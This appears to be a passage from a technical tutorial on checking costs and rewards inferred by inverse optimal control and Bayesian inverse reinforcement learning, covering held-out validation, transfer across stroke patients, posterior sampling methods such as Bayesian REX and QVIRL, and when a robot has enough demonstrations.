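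Testing one set of true weights is not enough, because the method may recover some weights and not others. With the wall at 0.8, a noise-free simulation recovers θ = 2, for which the hand stops at 0.67, but not θ = 1, for which the hand stops at the wall. Simulating a person who is more complicated than the method assumes is also useful. For example, if the simulated motor noise grows with the length of the reach and the fitted model ignores this, the error in the recovered weights shows how much the simplification could matter.

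If the method reports an interval for each weight, the engineer can repeat the simulation with many different true costs and count how often the interval contains the true weight. A 90% interval should contain it about 90% of the time.

### Predicting movements that the fit did not use

The next step is to solve the forward problem with the inferred weights and compare the resulting movement with held-out demonstrations, which are recordings not used in the fit. Bečanović and colleagues point out that studies using the residual method rarely solve the forward problem to validate their weights on human data. These studies need the check most because the residual method never computes a predicted movement. In the reaching example, the movement computed from its biased estimate of θ = 0.6 stops at 1.25 instead of 1.

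This bias can be hard to see in the errors on single reaches. If the person's stops have a standard deviation of 0.5, the root-mean-square prediction error is 0.56 for θ = 0.6, only slightly more than the 0.50 for the true weight. The bias is easier to see in an average. The average of 25 held-out stops has a standard error of 0.1, so a prediction of 1.25 is 2.5 standard errors from the true mean.

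The held-out data should be whole movements. If the cost is fitted to every second sample of a reach, the samples left out are almost identical to the ones used, so they barely test the fit. The forward solver should also start from a rough guess instead of the recorded movement. Otherwise it may settle in a local minimum near the recording and make the cost look better than it is.

A prediction error is also hard to judge without a comparison. The person's own variation between repeats shows roughly how low the error could go, and the average of the training recordings is a useful baseline prediction. An inferred cost is unlikely to predict further repeats of the same reach better than this average does, but it should predict better when the start or target changes.

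### Changing the start, target or person

To test whether an inferred cost transfers to new situations, the engineer can leave out every recording with a particular start or target, fit the cost to the rest, and predict the recordings left out. This reveals when a demonstrator always stops a fixed distance short of the target, but not when the shortfall is proportional to the distance of the movement. A failure is easier to explain if only one thing changes at a time, such as the start or the target.

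Testing the inferred cost on a new person is harder, because people differ in their bodies as well as their preferences. Bečanović, Bonnet and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Optimal Control of Muscle Force Sharing During Pathological Gait*, tried this with two men who had each had a stroke that weakened one side of the body. A leg has more muscles than it needs to produce its joint torques, so many combinations of muscle forces give the same step. Solving the forward problem means finding the lowest-cost combination at each instant.

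A bilevel search fitted weights for 15 candidate terms, separately for each man's weakened (paretic) leg and his other leg. Each fit covered ten gait cycles of 101 samples, so every trial set of weights required 1,010 small forward solves. Each fit took 5 to 10 hours.

The table gives the root-mean-square error in muscle force, with the correlation between predicted and observed forces in brackets. The last column uses the single term that worked best on the other man's corresponding leg. Man 1 was the more mobile of the two.

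| Leg tested | Cost fitted to this leg | Cost fitted to the other man's leg | Single term chosen on the other man's leg |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Man 1, non-paretic | 178 N (0.71) | 184 N (0.68) | 187 N (0.66) |
| Man 2, non-paretic | 205 N (0.88) | 216 N (0.86) | 208 N (0.87) |
| Man 1, paretic | 213 N (0.61) | 283 N (0.31) | 303 N (0.27) |
| Man 2, paretic | 165 N (0.85) | 257 N (0.57) | 264 N (0.55) |

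The costs for the non-paretic legs transferred with little loss, but those for the paretic legs transferred badly. Across people, the weighted costs were only slightly better than a single term, and on man 2's non-paretic leg they were slightly worse. The fits used all ten cycles from each leg, so the figures in the first column appear to describe data that the search had already used, and only the cross-person figures are clearly held out.

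Correlation and error are both necessary measures because correlation doesn't depend on scale. If the predicted forces were all half the right size, their correlation would still be 1. Man 2's non-paretic leg has a higher correlation than man 1's but also a larger error.

The weights are harder to interpret. For man 1's non-paretic leg, peak muscle activation received 94% of the weight, but that term alone gave an error of 214 N, compared with 178 N for the full mixture. This is probably because minimising the peak does not determine the forces in the less active muscles, which then depend on the other terms despite their small weights. Muscle power had the largest weight in both paretic legs. Bečanović and colleagues suggest this may reflect spasticity, but two men are too few to tell. The observed forces were also estimates from a model driven by the muscles' electrical activity, because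 nobody can measure all these forces directly in a living person.

### Comparing costs that fit equally well

The rank test can detect exact ambiguity before the fit, but with noisy data, many other weights usually fit almost as well as the best ones. An engineer can fit the data from many starting points, keep every set of weights whose held-out error is close to the lowest, and plan the robot's actual task with each. If the planned movements agree, the ambiguity doesn't matter for that task. If they disagree, the engineer should next record human behaviour in the situation where they differ most.

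For example, some weights all predict that the reach will stop at the wall, but with the wall removed, their predicted stopping points range from 0.8 to 2. A few unobstructed reaches would therefore separate them.

### A probability for every cost

Bayesian inference extends this comparison to all possible costs and gives each one a probability:

p(θ | data) ∝ p(data | θ) × p(θ).

The prior p(θ) describes what the observer believed before seeing the data, and the posterior p(θ | data) describes what they should believe afterwards. Suppose θ can only be 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2, and all four values are equally likely beforehand. After ten stops with a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.25, the Boltzmann model with β = 1 gives these values posterior probabilities of about 10%, 67%, 21% and 1%.

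If θ can take any value and there are enough data, the posterior is close to a normal distribution whose standard deviation is the standard error of θ. Each reach adds information equal to the variance of y², which is 1.125 at θ = 1. The standard error after n reaches is therefore 1/√(1.125n), or about 0.30 after 10 reaches and 0.09 after 100.

This interval assumes the model is right. For the undershooting demonstrator, the fit with β = 1 converges to θ = 1.42. After 100 reaches, the 95% interval runs from about 1.18 to 1.66, which excludes the true value of 1.

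### Sampling costs without repeated planning

A grid of candidate weights is too large when the cost has many terms, so the original Bayesian method, published by Ramachandran and Amir in 2007, uses Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC). MCMC proposes a small change to the cost, compares the new cost's probability with the current one's, and accepts or rejects the change accordingly. After many steps, the visited costs are samples from the posterior.

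The likelihood of an action depends on its Q-value under the proposed cost, and computing that value requires solving the forward problem. The method must therefore solve the forward problem for every proposal, including those it rejects. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2017) notes that the solver can start from the previous policy and often needs only a few more steps.

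That is not enough for large problems. In *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) say that a single sample for an Atari video game takes more than 10 hours of training on a graphics processor. At that rate, 100,000 samples would take over a century.

Bayesian REX generates 100,000 samples in about five minutes on a laptop. Like T-REX, it learns from ranked demonstrations, so it needs no forward solve. A neural network trained beforehand turns each game screen into 64 features. The method then freezes the network, adds up the features of each demonstration once, and samples only the linear weights. With 12 demonstrations, computing their total rewards for each newly proposed set of weights takes 768 multiplications. The five minutes do not include training the network beforehand or a policy afterwards.

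The speed of Bayesian REX depends on having rankings. In small grid worlds, it did better than standard Bayesian inference when the demonstrations were imperfect but ranked, but much worse when it had more than five optimal demonstrations and only artificial rankings.

The samples can also reveal when a policy exploits an error in the learned reward. In the shooting game Beam Rider, a policy that did nothing scored no points, yet its average predicted reward was 102.5, compared with 57.6 for the best trained policy. But the 5th percentile of its predicted reward was −1,557, compared with 31.5 for the trained policy.

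The results for the game Breakout were less clear. A policy that scored 401 points had a 5th percentile of −370, while one that did nothing had 1.0. Brown and colleagues suggest that the good policy reached parts of the game that no demonstration covered. A low percentile can therefore mean that behaviour is unfamiliar rather than bad. After the researchers added one ranked run of each policy and sampled again, the predicted order was correct.

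Newer methods avoid the forward solve without needing rankings. Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024) introduced one, ValueWalk, in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. It samples Q-values instead of costs and, like IQ-Learn, gets each cost from the Bellman equation. It computes the likelihood from the Q-values and the prior from the costs. Both are differentiable, so the sampler can use their gradients to take long steps towards probable values instead of small random ones.

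Variational methods are faster still, because they fit a distribution of a chosen shape instead of drawing samples from the exact one. AVRIL, from *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Chan and van der Schaar, 2021), keeps a single estimate of Q, so it underestimates the uncertainty in the cost. QVIRL, from *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026), learns a joint Gaussian distribution over the Q-values.

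The Bellman equation also involves the lowest Q-value in the next state, and the lowest of several Gaussian quantities is not Gaussian. If two actions have independent Gaussian Q-values, each with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the lower one has a mean of 0.72. QVIRL replaces the distribution of the lowest Q-value with a Gaussian that has approximately the same mean and variance, so the Bellman equation still gives a Gaussian distribution for the cost.

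Bajgar and colleagues tested the intervals on simulated demonstrators in 100 random grid worlds. The 90% intervals contained the true reward in 90% of states for QVIRL, 89% for ValueWalk and 52% for AVRIL. The demonstrators followed the Boltzmann model that the methods assume, so the test shows that QVIRL's approximation is accurate but doesn't show whether its intervals would hold for real people. QVIRL also learned two Atari games from raw images, but it needs a finite list of actions, so an engineer would have to divide a robot arm's continuous torques into levels or adapt the method.

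### Deciding when there are enough demonstrations

A robot can use the posterior to decide when to stop asking for demonstrations. Trinh, Chen and Brown (2024), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, base the decision on normalised regret, which in terms of costs is

(cost of the robot's policy − lowest possible cost) / (cost of a random policy − lowest possible cost).

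A regret of 0 is optimal, and 1 is no better than random. The robot computes this regret under each sampled cost and stops asking when the 95th percentile is at or below a threshold the person has chosen. A small set of samples could underestimate the percentile, so the method uses a slightly higher value. With 100 samples, for example, it uses roughly the 98th smallest instead of the 95th.

In the reaching example with four possible weights, the robot plans with the most probable one, θ = 1, and stops at 1. If the random policy stops anywhere between 0 and 2 with equal probability, the robot's normalised regret is 0 when the true θ is 1, 0.11 when it is 1.5, and 0.25 when it is 0.5 or 2. After ten demonstrations, the combined probability of 0.5 and 2 is 12%, so the 95th percentile of normalised regret is 0.25. After 20 demonstrations with the same mean and variance, their combined probability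 is 2% and the 95th percentile falls to 0.11. With a threshold of 0.2, the robot would ask for more demonstrations after ten but not after 20.

Trinh and colleagues tested the method on two simulated tasks with discrete states (a grid world and driving) and two with continuous states (landing a spacecraft and steering around lava). They compared it with two simpler stopping rules. One stops when the learned policy has not changed for several demonstrations. The other stops when the policy correctly predicts a held-out set.

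The regret rule was much more accurate than the unchanged-policy rule at detecting whether the robot had reached the threshold. Its accuracy was not significantly different from the held-out rule's, but it needed fewer demonstrations. It also needed fewer demonstrations than the unchanged-policy rule in the continuous tasks, but more in the discrete ones. In a smaller test, accuracy stayed above 95% until about 30% of the demonstrations were suboptimal.

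Eleven people then taught a simulated robot in the grid world and the driving task. The regret threshold was 0.3, and the participants did not know which rule the robot was using. They rated each final policy from 1 to 5.

| Stopping rule | Grid: share of states demonstrated | Grid: rating | Driving: share of states demonstrated | Driving: rating |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Regret bound | 0.22 | 4.31 | 0.25 | 4.15 |
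| Unchanged policy | 0.45 | 3.47 | 0.69 | 3.00 |
| Held-out set | 0.64 | 4.00 | 0.60 | 4.00 |

The reductions in the number of demonstrations were statistically significant, but the differences in ratings were not. People's demonstrations were suboptimal 14% of the time in the grid world and 8% of the time in the driving task.

The robot has to run MCMC again after each new demonstration, which takes a lot of computation. Trinh and colleagues also suggest calibrating β beforehand. The rule accounts only for costs and behaviour that the model can represent, so a robot learning from the undershooting demonstrator would eventually conclude that it had enough demonstrations even though its weights were still wrong.

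### What to report about computation

A claimed speed-up is hard to interpret unless both methods reached similar accuracy on the same task. A useful report also gives:

- **Wall-clock time**, including any training before the fit and planning after it, with the spread across starting points and the number of failed runs.
- **Hardware**, including the processor, the number of cores used and any graphics processor. The comparison by Brown and colleagues names both machines, so readers can see that the faster method ran on the weaker one.
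- **Forward solves**, with the solver's tolerance and whether each solve started from the previous solution. This count allows comparisons between studies that used different computers.
- **Environment interactions**, with real and simulated steps counted separately. The total should include steps used to learn the dynamics or collect reference data.
- **Tuning**, including how many settings the researchers tried and which data they used to choose between them. Bajgar and colleagues disclose that they tuned AVRIL on separate grid worlds by comparing its output with near-exact posteriors, an advantage it would not have in practice.

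### Symptoms, likely causes and remedies

Several of these causes can occur together, so it is worth repeating the checks after each remedy.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Different starting points give different weights but the same movement | Correlated cost terms, or too little variety in the recordings | Record movements for which the terms disagree, or drop a term |
| Different starting points give different weights and different errors | Local minima in the outer search | Use more starting points and keep the fit with the lowest error |
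| Simulated weights come back correctly without noise but not with it | The residual method favours flat costs | Estimate the intended movement too, or match predicted to observed motion |
| The fitted movement changes when the solver starts slightly away from it | The fit found a maximum or saddle point | Reject the weights and fit again from another starting point |
| The error stays high whatever the weights | A missing cost term or a wrong body model | Measure the distance to the nearest movement the terms can produce, then revise the terms or the model |
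| The cost fits the recorded targets but fails on new ones | A missing term, or a flexible cost that has memorised the recordings | Add the term and fit several targets together |
| The cost works for one person but not another | Different bodies, preferences or biases | Fit each person separately, or share only the terms that transfer |
| The average movement is right but the predicted scatter is wrong | A wrong β, or sensor noise treated as choice | Fit β and measure the sensor noise separately |
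| Intervals are narrow, but different targets give incompatible weights | A systematic error or a wrong model of the person | Measure the bias in a task with a known goal |
| The weights have no effect on the predicted movement | A wall or joint limit determines the movement | Move the target or the limit |
| A few samples dominate the estimate of Z | The sampler rarely produces low-cost movements | Move the sampler towards low cost, or use shorter windows |
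| The policy from training works, but a new one trained on the same cost fails | The cost is accurate only near the movements used in training | Collect more varied movements, or keep the original policy |
| A useless policy gets a high predicted reward | The demonstrations never ruled it out | Check the lower percentiles, then add a ranked example of it |
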